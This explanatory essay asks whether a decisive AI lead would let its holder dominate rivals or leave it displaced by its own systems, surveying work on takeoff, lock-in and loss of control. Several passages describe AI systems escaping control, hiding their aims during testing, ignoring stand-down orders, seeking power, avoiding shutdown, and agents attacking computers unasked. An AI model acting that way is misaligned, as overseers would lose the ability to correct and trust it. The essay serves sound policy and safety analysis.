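# Would a decisive AI lead give its holder lasting control over rivals, or make it dependent on its own systems?

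## What a decisive lead is, and control over whom

Governments and companies are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and many of them believe that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. US President Donald Trump expressed this belief on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him about slowing down or regulating AI. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed.

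Advisers to Congress had reached a similar view two years before. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security, made ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", modelled on the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence priority rating for the supplies those companies need. All twelve members voted for the report. Their stated goal was American "leadership", but like Trump, they did not say how much power it would bring or for how long.

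It is also unclear who "wins". The holder of a lead may be a state, a company or a smaller group. In each case, a limited number of people, the controllers, give the AI systems their instructions. They can fare better or worse than the country or company they belong to.

### The systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A system that could both draft a treaty and repair a bank's software to a professional standard would be a candidate. Even an excellent chess program would not, because it does only one task. Definitions vary in how much ability they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans on most tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defines it as systems that "would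 surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in practically every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. For example, such a system might complete in a month weapons research that would take a national laboratory twenty years.

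An intelligence explosion could connect the two. This is the rapid progress that occurs when AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 description of the idea. A machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and the cycle could continue until humans were far behind. Today, the cycle might begin with a model that finds a cheaper way to train its successor. The successor, being more capable, would find a larger saving sooner. Rendall and colleagues note that the cycle could also run through better chips and faster chip production, and they see its early stages in the work AI coding agents already do for AI engineers.

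The speed of the loop affects whether anyone gets far ahead. Pimpale contrasts a fast takeoff, in which a system goes from human level to strong superintelligence in hours or weeks, with a slow one that takes months or years. In a slow takeoff, several projects may improve quickly at the same time, with none much more capable than the others. Pimpale thinks the slow version fits today's language models better.

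### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes the definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". A state would have such an advantage if it could disable every rival's missiles, submarines and command posts before any rival fired.

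Later writers have altered the definition. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by an opponent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Pimpale requires the ability to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own, and the political will to use that ability. On this view, a germ that could kill 99 per cent of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but would not give a democracy one, because no democracy would use it.

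These differences in wording affect which leads count as decisive. Under Bostrom's definition, an advantage that lasts two weeks could be decisive if that is long enough to take over the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* also requires that the holder be able to keep what it took. Trump's "wins" fits either definition, and much of the disagreement about AI leads is about whether the holder could keep what it took.

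*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) stresses that any such advantage is also relative. Superintelligence would give a state a decisive military edge only over states without it, and only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. If two rivals acquired equally good systems in the same month, neither would gain much on the other, however capable the systems were.

A holder that fully used a decisive strategic advantage would create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Like a liberal democracy, a singleton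 could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends.

Bostrom thought that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Its character would then matter enormously. When a single state goes bad today, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can look to better-run countries as examples. None of these remedies would work against a bad singleton. Bostrom's third candidate for the agency in charge was a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing could thwart its plans, so a singleton under his definition need not be run by a human.

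### Models, deployed power and who leads now

A lead in models means having the most capable AI, while a lead in deployed power means getting more done with AI in factories, ministries and armed forces, which usually takes longer. Suppose a company's model designs a far better missile interceptor. The company's home country is no safer until engineers have tested the design, factories have made thousands of copies and crews have learned to use them. Pimpale reports that critics of the idea of decisive advantage often raise this problem. They argue that a wonder weapon may need large amounts of energy and many physical experiments, may fit badly into existing forces, and may fail when first tried in the field.

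The writer Dan Wang makes the same distinction for whole economies in a 2025 letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang prefers to speak of winning "the AI future" rather than a race. That means building good models and also achieving diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and, by imitation, trade, theft or publication, to rivals. For the United States, Wang's list includes more electric power, a revival of manufacturing, and companies and workers who use the technology. Without these, China might do better once computing power stops being the main constraint. Diffusion can also weaken the leader's position abroad. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that if advanced AI spread gradually, as industrial machinery did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

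As of December 2026 the United States leads in models, with Chinese developers some months behind. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated the president's claim half true in January, because industry leaders and experts put Chinese models just a few months behind American ones. The American advantage in the quality and quantity of AI chips was much larger. Wang's estimate in the Lowy Institute piece is similar: China is behind "but not by years", the gap shrinks and grows, and Chinese models that anyone can download have won customers abroad, including some American technology companies. These comparisons cover models and chips, and they show little about how much either country's industry or armed forces gain from AI. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build the American models, so the lead is a national one only as far as Washington can direct those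 companies or draw on their work.

### Two questions and four outcomes

A decisive AI lead raises two questions about control. The first is whether the lead gives its holder power over other states and companies, and for how long. The second is whether the holder keeps power over the AI systems that produce the lead.

Whether the holder of a decisive lead can control its own AI systems depends heavily on alignment, the degree to which a system's aims match what its controllers intend. If a health ministry tells a system to shorten hospital waiting lists, and the system does so by removing patients who still need treatment, it is badly aligned even though it followed the instruction. The controllers' intentions don't have to be good for a system to be aligned with them, so a surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator wants is well aligned with the dictator.

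*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into camps. One camp expects the first superintelligence to make its owner dominant, and another expects it to escape human control. The paper finds that these two camps largely agree on how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether the operators will have the technical means to keep such a system under control. In the language of international relations, Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped might occupy the top of the hierarchy itself.

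The answer also affects what it is rational for a state to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between great powers as a game in which the key variable is how harmful losing control would be. Depending on the conditions, a state's self-interest favours either racing or a moratorium on superintelligence. The conditions that favour a moratorium become likelier as states come to see losing control as more harmful.

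The two questions have separate answers, which gives four combinations. The scenes in the table are imaginary.

| | Controllers keep power over the systems | Controllers lose power over the systems |
|---|---|---|
| The lead gives lasting power over rivals | A president's AI-run defences can stop any missile. Rival capitals accept the president's terms, and the systems stand down when the president tells them to. | Rival capitals have disarmed. The systems that disarmed them now set the terms, and the president's orders no longer change anything. |
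| Rivals keep their independence | A Chinese laboratory matches the best American model within months. Both governments use AI as a tool and go on deterring each other. | AI systems run the armies and economies of both powers. Neither government can redirect its own systems or switch them off, and neither country dominates the other. |

People who talk about winning the race usually assume the top left cell. In the top right cell, the country has beaten its rivals but its government has lost power. A holder could also move between cells, for instance by commanding its systems for ten years and then losing control of them.

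### Dependence and displacement

A government may be unable to manage without its AI and still be in charge. Dependence is how much the controllers would lose if they had to do without a system, given their best alternative. Displacement is the outcome in which AI systems decide what happens and the controllers no longer do. A modern city depends heavily on electricity, and a week without it would cause serious trouble for water pumps, hospitals and shops. But electricity has no goals, and the council still sets the budget. Dependence also varies with the alternative, so a hospital with its own generators depends less on the grid than one without, even if both draw the same power on an ordinary day.

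*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Commanding other things is only a means to this, and sometimes a poor one. A farmer who cannot cook, for example, goes hungry even after a great harvest. They therefore argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In a long blackout, a city can no longer do what it set out to do, even though nobody has taken it over. A government that depended on AI systems could be just as helpless if they broke down, even though nothing had displaced it.

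Displacement is also possible in principle without much dependence. A superintelligent system still under test might seize power from people who had never relied on it. The more familiar worry is that dependence makes displacement easier, because controllers who rely on a system too much to switch it off have lost one means of correcting it.

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level. A cabinet might still control decisions about war and peace after losing all control over how its ministries handle pensions. A president might remain in control when a parliament did not. Any claim that "the United States" would control its AI therefore needs to specify who in the United States would control what.

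### Three positions

Some writers hold that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others and keep them subdued, while still controlling its own AI. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. Others expect the winner to fall under the control of systems it cannot direct, whatever those systems do to its rivals. Still others doubt that a lead will become decisive, because they expect rivals to catch up or attack first.

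Wang is among these doubters and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence. The prospect of attack depends more on fear than on technology. A government has a reason to act before a rival's lead is complete if it believes the rival would use that lead to destroy its country, a possibility that *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling".

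## The case that a decisive lead brings lasting dominance

The belief that the winner of an AI race would dominate everyone else rests on five claims:

1. AI progress speeds itself up, because AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI.
2. A lead of a few months therefore grows into a large gap in capability.
3. That gap gives the holder far better weapons and a far stronger economy.
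4. The holder can use this superiority to stop rivals' AI programmes, and so stay ahead.
5. The AI systems do what their controllers tell them to do.

The argument depends on all five. If progress didn't speed itself up, for instance, a rival six months behind might reach the same point just six months later. If the systems disobeyed, the argument would fail at every stage, because the controllers need them for research, weapons and enforcement.

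Few writers defend the whole list. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described how self-improving AI could lead to world domination, largely to warn readers about a machine that nobody could control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and wanted the United States to win. In essays published since 2024, Dario Amodei has argued more cautiously that democracies should try to turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage over autocracies. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips he wants to restrict.

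### How a small lead could grow

As long as people do the research, their number and ability limit how fast AI improves. Believers in dominance, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, expect this to change once AI systems do most of the research. The pace would then depend on how good the best available systems are at research, and the leader would have the best ones. The gap would therefore widen at an increasing rate, and even a small initial lead could become impossible to close.

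In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. But he added that this was starting to happen across the industry. If rivals' systems speed up their research too, the leader may not pull further ahead.

Aschenbrenner argues most directly that a short lead could become a large gap. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Anthropic made a similar prediction in a pitch to investors, saying that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds.

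The American lead over China has not widened sharply so far, at least when measured in months. Amodei judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. In December 2026 Chinese developers were still some months behind. However, the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same, because a six-month lag covers twice as much improvement when models improve twice as fast.

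### Whether gradual progress could be enough

Bostrom pictured one project pulling away from the world during an intelligence explosion. Many people found this implausible and expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many firms and countries improving steadily and copying one another. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might gain a decisive advantage even then. He assumed, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano had forecast, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and put the chance of such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

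Kokotajlo argues from history, using the Elo system, which rates chess players so that a 400-point difference gives the stronger player about a 90 per cent chance of winning. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead was enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, and technology now moves ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough. If it moves a hundred times as fast, less than four months should be enough.

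Kokotajlo then explained how a project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Every project can use published ideas, but a secret idea helps only the project that found it. Suppose the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year, the leader finds another 20 that it keeps secret, and its closest rival finds and keeps 10. After five years the leader has 50 more ideas than the rival, even though most of the ideas it uses came from elsewhere. Some secrets would leak, but Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because people would still run the companies and do much of the spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

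Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage") explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example above, the rival learns 100 ideas a year, so a gap of 50 ideas amounts to six months. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, the rival learns 1,000 ideas a year and closes the same gap in under three weeks. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need 500 secret ideas. Faster innovation therefore shortens the leader's actual lead as much as it shortens the lead needed for conquest.

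Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. If a strong tailwind provides most of the push for both cars, as public research does for AI projects, the time between them shrinks.

The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on how much of its progress comes from inside the project. Kokotajlo's review suggests that a single corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The AI research that companies now do with their own systems matters because the gains can stay inside a laboratory when its unreleased models build their successors. Rivals share in progress that comes from published papers, better chips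 that anyone can buy, or staff who change employers.

The historical comparison has other weaknesses. A German army sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and munitions, because the older economy could not have supplied them. In Afghanistan after 2001, the United States fought opponents whose serious weapons mostly dated from the 1980s, and still suffered a political defeat.

The thirty-year figure also comes from countries that already controlled a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2019, an AI project spending a billion dollars a year was perhaps a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, and would have had to double about seventeen times to match it. This objection is somewhat weaker now that AI companies have grown. By September 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing expected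 to exceed two trillion dollars.

Secrecy also limits a project's funding, because a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less and can buy fewer chips. This matters more if the rest of the economy is booming. AI companies partly avoid the problem by selling access to their models while keeping their methods secret. A government could avoid it altogether by taxing the booming economy to pay for a secret project.

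Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had adopted, agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replies in his review that a company would not have to fight the United States government if it could take control of that government by using advanced technology for lobbying and activism, and perhaps some trickery. He usually imagined that AI systems would already have taken over the company.

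### From better AI to power over rivals

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest account of how better AI would lead to military superiority. According to the passages in Amadori and colleagues, he expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and sensors that greatly improve missile defence. Robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear-armed states, and that armies without superintelligence would be outclassed within years. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

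Most of these examples describe what a much better AI might build, but not how better models would become deployed power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter about education and AI, points out that drones need minerals, components, energy, factories, trained engineers and supply lines. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when one side can do something the other cannot counter, such as launching cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

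Amodei's reasoning supports part of this objection. In the DeepSeek essay, he argues that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China might take a commanding lead in everything, because of its large industrial base and because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. If industry can decide the outcome when AI is equal, an American lead in models has to be large enough to outweigh China's factories. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would build factories too, in an industrial explosion. His military case therefore depends on extremely fast economic growth.

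The holder must also be willing and able to use its power to keep others from catching up. Amadori and colleagues explain that it could make its position permanent by stopping every other AI programme by threat or by force. Some believers in dominance hope to avoid both threats and force. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. These peaceful versions work only if the losing side concludes that it has lost and waits for the offer.

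Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list what an American national project would have to do in this scenario. It would have to keep its lead in AI and convert that lead into a decisive advantage over other countries, while avoiding war, keeping the technology from terrorists, preventing a seizure of power at home and avoiding building systems that escape control. Barnett and Scher leave how to convert the lead as an open research question, and they find earlier accounts of such scenarios often vague. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, and they judge that the national project would carry a high risk of both war and loss of control.

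### The assumption that the systems obey

The claim that AI systems will obey their operators usually gets the least argument. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that operators will be able to control superintelligence central to the dominance doctrine. They cite as an example OpenAI's announcement of a project to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI said it was optimistic but could not guarantee success, so the announcement gives a government little reason to expect that the systems will obey.

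Bostrom and Kokotajlo, two of the writers who did most to show that an AI lead could be decisive, did not assume that the people who funded the AI would control it. Bostrom treated control as the main unsolved problem. Kokotajlo wrote that he was interested in decisive advantages partly because an unaligned AI in the leading project might take over the world. If people did keep control, he thought, they might use their power for something more limited, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

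Bauschard accuses Amodei of assuming obedience as well. He says Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet treats Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. But the passage Bauschard quotes makes obedience a condition of Chinese dominance. In it, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and that if their systems stay under control, China could "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard is right, though, that the passage offers little argument for the step from a lead in AI to military domination. Its one example is AI-driven drones.

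### How Amodei's view has moved

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He wrote that if China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time. Because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether the American-led side would stay ahead. He wanted strict export controls on chips to give it that lead. In a footnote, he said the aim was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance while still letting them share AI's benefits in science and medicine.

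A year later Amodei still wanted to deny China chips, but he paid more attention to what democracies might do with such power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubted whether existing social and political systems were mature enough to wield it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also called for laws to protect civil liberties, great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and guardrails that apply to everyone.

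By September 2026 Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, because unchecked self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Amodei still rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and still supported export controls.

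Amodei's view of who should lead has hardly changed, but his view of self-improvement has. In 2025 he thought it might make a democratic lead permanent, but by 2026 he saw it as a danger that the law should restrain. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he now also sees the American lead over China as a limit on how far democracies can slow down. An eight-month lead, for example, would allow them at most eight months of extra safety work before China caught up.

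The New Indian Express sees a tension in Amodei's asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible only if chip controls, tighter security and measures against copying American models slow China more than the speed limits slow American companies. Chip controls would therefore have to contribute more to the lead than they did in 2025, because American companies would be giving up some of the self-improvement that was supposed to keep them ahead.

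### Why dominance might last

No powerful regime has yet proved permanent. Founders die and their heirs quarrel, later officials care less about the founders' aims, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove many of these causes of collapse. They conclude that people with AGI could record a detailed set of goals without losing any information, then build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those goals until some outside force stopped them. Such institutions could plausibly last for millions of years.

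The argument relies on differences between digital and human minds. Because a digital mind can be copied, a ruler who trusted one system could put copies of it in every ministry and army unit, and would no longer have to win the loyalty of each new generation of officers. Digital minds also need not age, and operators could restore one from a backup if it broke down, so the regime would never face the struggle over succession that follows a dictator's death.

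Digital storage can also preserve goals exactly. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its goals and regularly compares them, correcting any copy that differs from the other two. If each digit in each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of damage between checks, the chance that two copies of the same digit are damaged before the next check is about three in a trillion. A written constitution can survive for centuries, but its readers may come to understand the words differently. A regime with digital minds could store one from the founding period and ask it what the founders meant.

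Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's strongest claim about duration assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution and give it the means to defend itself. Their argument therefore explains how dominance could last, but leaves open whether a single state or company could achieve it. Lasting dominance could also be harmful. Barnett and Scher list the locking in of harmful values, for example by a stable global dictatorship, among the main catastrophic risks of AI.

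The same methods would also protect mistakes. If a president told the systems to keep the peace, they might take this to mean preventing every public protest. Comparing copies would catch random damage, but not a misunderstanding that all the copies share, and restoring a system from its backup would restore the misunderstanding too. A disloyal system would have similar protection. If it had behaved well in testing, the president might install it in every ministry, including the one responsible for detecting disloyal systems. Identical copies would have less reason to betray one another's plots than an ordinary dictator's generals, who have different ambitions.

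A cautious holder could test its systems for decades before making anything permanent. During that time its dominance would still depend on mortal leaders and their successors, and a capable enough system might hide its aims throughout the tests. The holder would also have to decide whether anyone should be able to change the systems' goals afterwards. If changes were possible, a thief, a usurper or a later president might replace the founders' goals, but if the goals were fixed, no leader could correct a mistake or act on second thoughts.

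## The case that the winner ends up in the hands of its own systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects AI to take power away from whoever builds it first, while believers in dominance expect it to give the builder power. He leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest AI systems and released his essay *Control Inversion* in November 2025. In it, he argues that a tool grants power to its user, but that AI absorbs power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. An excavator digs where its driver points it, but a system that runs a whole port decides, in place of the port's managers, which ships to unload, which cranes to buy and which complaints to answer.

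Aguirre writes that the first to build superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all". If he is right, a race to build it would defeat its own purpose, because it would determine only who released an uncontrollable power into the world.

He does not object to every powerful system. An earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), traced the danger to a combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts protein shapes may be better at it than any chemist, but it does nothing until someone gives it a protein. People are so effective because they have all three properties, and a system that also had them could replace people altogether.

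### What control would require

Aguirre defines meaningful human control of an AI system as the ability to understand what it does, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. If AI ran a country's air defences, the president would need to be able to understand why it had classed an aircraft as hostile, change what it protects, forbid it to fire on airliners, call off an interception and switch it off.

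A system can be aligned without meeting these conditions. A well-aligned air defence system might make excellent decisions and still ignore an order to stand down because it judged the order mistaken. Aguirre points out that governments have put enormous effort into controlling their most powerful weapons. No president would accept a nuclear missile that decided for itself when to launch, even if it decided well.

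Aguirre gives three reasons why people could not keep this kind of control over superintelligence. First, control is adversarial, and the controllers would eventually lose to something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, whatever restrictions they began with. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would be so much faster and more complex, and would think so much more deeply, that human control would become impossible or meaningless. Third, competition undermines safeguards, because developers race one another, businesses have economic reasons to delegate, and autonomous systems may spread by themselves.

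The argument about mismatch would still apply in a peaceful and cautious world, because an international agreement could end the race without making people think any faster. It is also the least familiar of the three arguments, and Aguirre illustrates it with a story about a company.

### The slow executive

In his newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark retells a story about a company whose human chief executive experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of everyone else in it. When the executive goes to sleep, several working weeks pass at the company. The staff mean well, but they cannot leave every question until morning, so they work around the executive and gradually make more of the decisions themselves to keep the company running at its own speed. Clark, whose employer is trying to build very powerful AI, found this "quite persuasive".

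A company year passes in about a week of the executive's time, so two company days go by during a one-hour meeting. An executive who works forty hours a week can give 48 minutes of attention to each week of the company's business. The table applies Aguirre's five conditions to the story, using invented examples.

| Condition | What the executive can still do | What the executive cannot do |
|---|---|---|
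| Understand the company | Read summaries that the staff write | Check more than a tiny fraction of the work behind them |
| Change its goals | Order it to stop making weapons, which will matter for years | Decide what the order means for each of several thousand contracts |
| Set limits | Forbid bribery in advance | Rule on a doubtful payment before the staff have to make it |
| Overrule a decision | Cancel a factory that takes three years to build | Reject a deal that the staff must accept or refuse within two weeks, which is less than seven hours of the executive's time |
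| Shut it down | Order the company to close | Find out, before giving the order, everything that customers and suppliers would lose |

The executive therefore keeps some power over matters that change slowly, such as what the company should be doing in ten years, because those decisions can wait ten weeks. The executive loses control of urgent matters and has to take most of the facts on trust. This can happen even if everyone at the company is loyal. Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt overnight and production stops for a fortnight. Afterwards the managers adopt a rule that they may change suppliers without asking, and the executive approves it. Each rule like this is sensible, but after a hundred of them the executive has few decisions left to approve.

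The executive could instead order the staff to wait for permission. The company would then move at the executive's pace, and rivals that had not given that order would overtake it. A holder with a very long lead could wait more often without being overtaken than one with a rival close behind, so the problem is less serious for a holder that has already won than for one still racing.

People who act slowly already control organisations that act fast. Many company boards meet only a few times a year, and voters choose a government every few years, yet both can dismiss the people in charge. This works partly because auditors, courts, newspapers and opposition parties work at the same speed as the people they watch. An executive much slower than the staff has such help only if some of the staff are independent of the others. In a country run by AI, the only watchers fast enough would also be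 AI systems, and the people in control would have to decide which of them to believe.

Speed is only part of the mismatch. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, tells the executive story with staff a hundred times faster, then compares a person controlling superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the fern could not understand or direct anything the company did. The chapter supports the comparison with the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary. A thermostat that can only turn a heater on and off can keep a room warm, but it cannot also control the humidity.

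The law limits how much a person can control, but it does not rule out controlling a few things that matter. A taxi passenger chooses the destination without touching the pedals. The fern lacks control because it cannot name a destination, but people can. Aguirre says only that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and he concedes in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. It is harder to say whether a passenger who cannot follow the route is really in control, and mathematics alone will not settle that question.

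### Whether a lead can be both decisive and controllable

Aguirre's conclusion depends on disputed claims about what superintelligence would be like. In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman try to reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want to race. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would follow.

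The harm from losing control would be extreme, because a system that could overwhelm the armed forces of every great power could also overwhelm those of the state that built it. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need people to fire them, superintelligence could act by itself, and Katzke and Futerman think much of its military value would come from this ability.

They also argue that loss of control would be more likely. To be decisive, the system would have to beat today's armies, every other advanced AI system of its time, and any plausible coalition of states and systems. Since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, a decisive lead suggests extremely rapid improvement around the level of superintelligence, perhaps through an intelligence explosion. Such rapid improvement makes control hard, because a method that works on one system may fail on a successor a hundred times as capable,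 and researchers would have very little time to invent another. A race makes control harder still by drawing people and money away from research on it.

The point about harm is strongest if the system commands weapons itself. If it only designs them, and people build, inspect and operate them, it cannot directly turn them on the holder's own forces. It might still hide a flaw in a design or persuade an official to give it more access, but it would need human help for longer. The holder could make itself somewhat safer this way, but it would get its weapons more slowly and lose some of its lead.

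The claim that a decisive lead requires explosive progress is easier to doubt. A holder might gain its lead without general superintelligence by building several narrow systems, each far better than people at one military task, such as tracking submarines, breaking into command networks or guiding interceptors. None would need to understand politics or make long-term plans, so each would be easier to control. Katzke and Futerman themselves acknowledge that several superhuman narrow systems might bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI.

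But a decisive advantage needs all the parts to work together before a rival can adapt. If the submarine tracker succeeds but the interceptors fail, the rival's land-based missiles still get through. Someone has to decide when every part is good enough, coordinate the attack and respond to surprises. If people do this, their speed limits the operation. If an AI system does it, that system begins to resemble the general, autonomous AI the holder was trying to avoid. Narrow superiority is probably easier to control, but it is far from clear that it could be decisive against a great power.

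A holder might also pull ahead slowly. Suppose that an eightfold gap in capability would be decisive, and that the holder's AI doubles in capability every year while its closest rival's doubles every two years. If they start level, the gap reaches eightfold after six years. If both improved twelve times as fast, it would take six months. The final lead is the same, but in the slow case the controllers have six years in total to test successive generations before trusting each with more.

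Katzke and Futerman consider this route less likely. The losing states would see the result coming and could resort to espionage or military force long before the lead was complete. Gradual gains also tend to spread across borders. The controllers would have more years to understand their systems, but rivals would also have more time to copy, steal or attack them.

Neither reason rules out the slow route. Rivals may not recognise the danger, or may decide that a war would be worse. The holder can also reduce how much of its technology spreads by restricting chip exports and keeping its best models secret. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore gives good reason to think that a decisive lead tends to come with loss of control, but does not show that it must. Aguirre also accepts that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers expanded its capability gradually and could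 prove mathematically that it met its specification. That would be slow and would require an almost complete reversal of how companies build AI today.

The argument also does not make racing irrational for a single state that expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because the risk of disaster is 10 per cent rather than 20. If it thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 per cent, it would hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer to hold back if it could trust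 the other to do the same.

### The system at the top of the hierarchy

Scholars of international relations call the international system anarchic because no authority stands above states. According to neorealist theory, this pushes states with very different aims to seek power, since nobody else will reliably protect them. Rendall and colleagues liken this to a common argument about AI, that a system with almost any goal has a better chance of achieving it if it has more power and resources and nobody switches it off. A system designed to cut pollution has as much reason to avoid being switched off as one designed to win wars.

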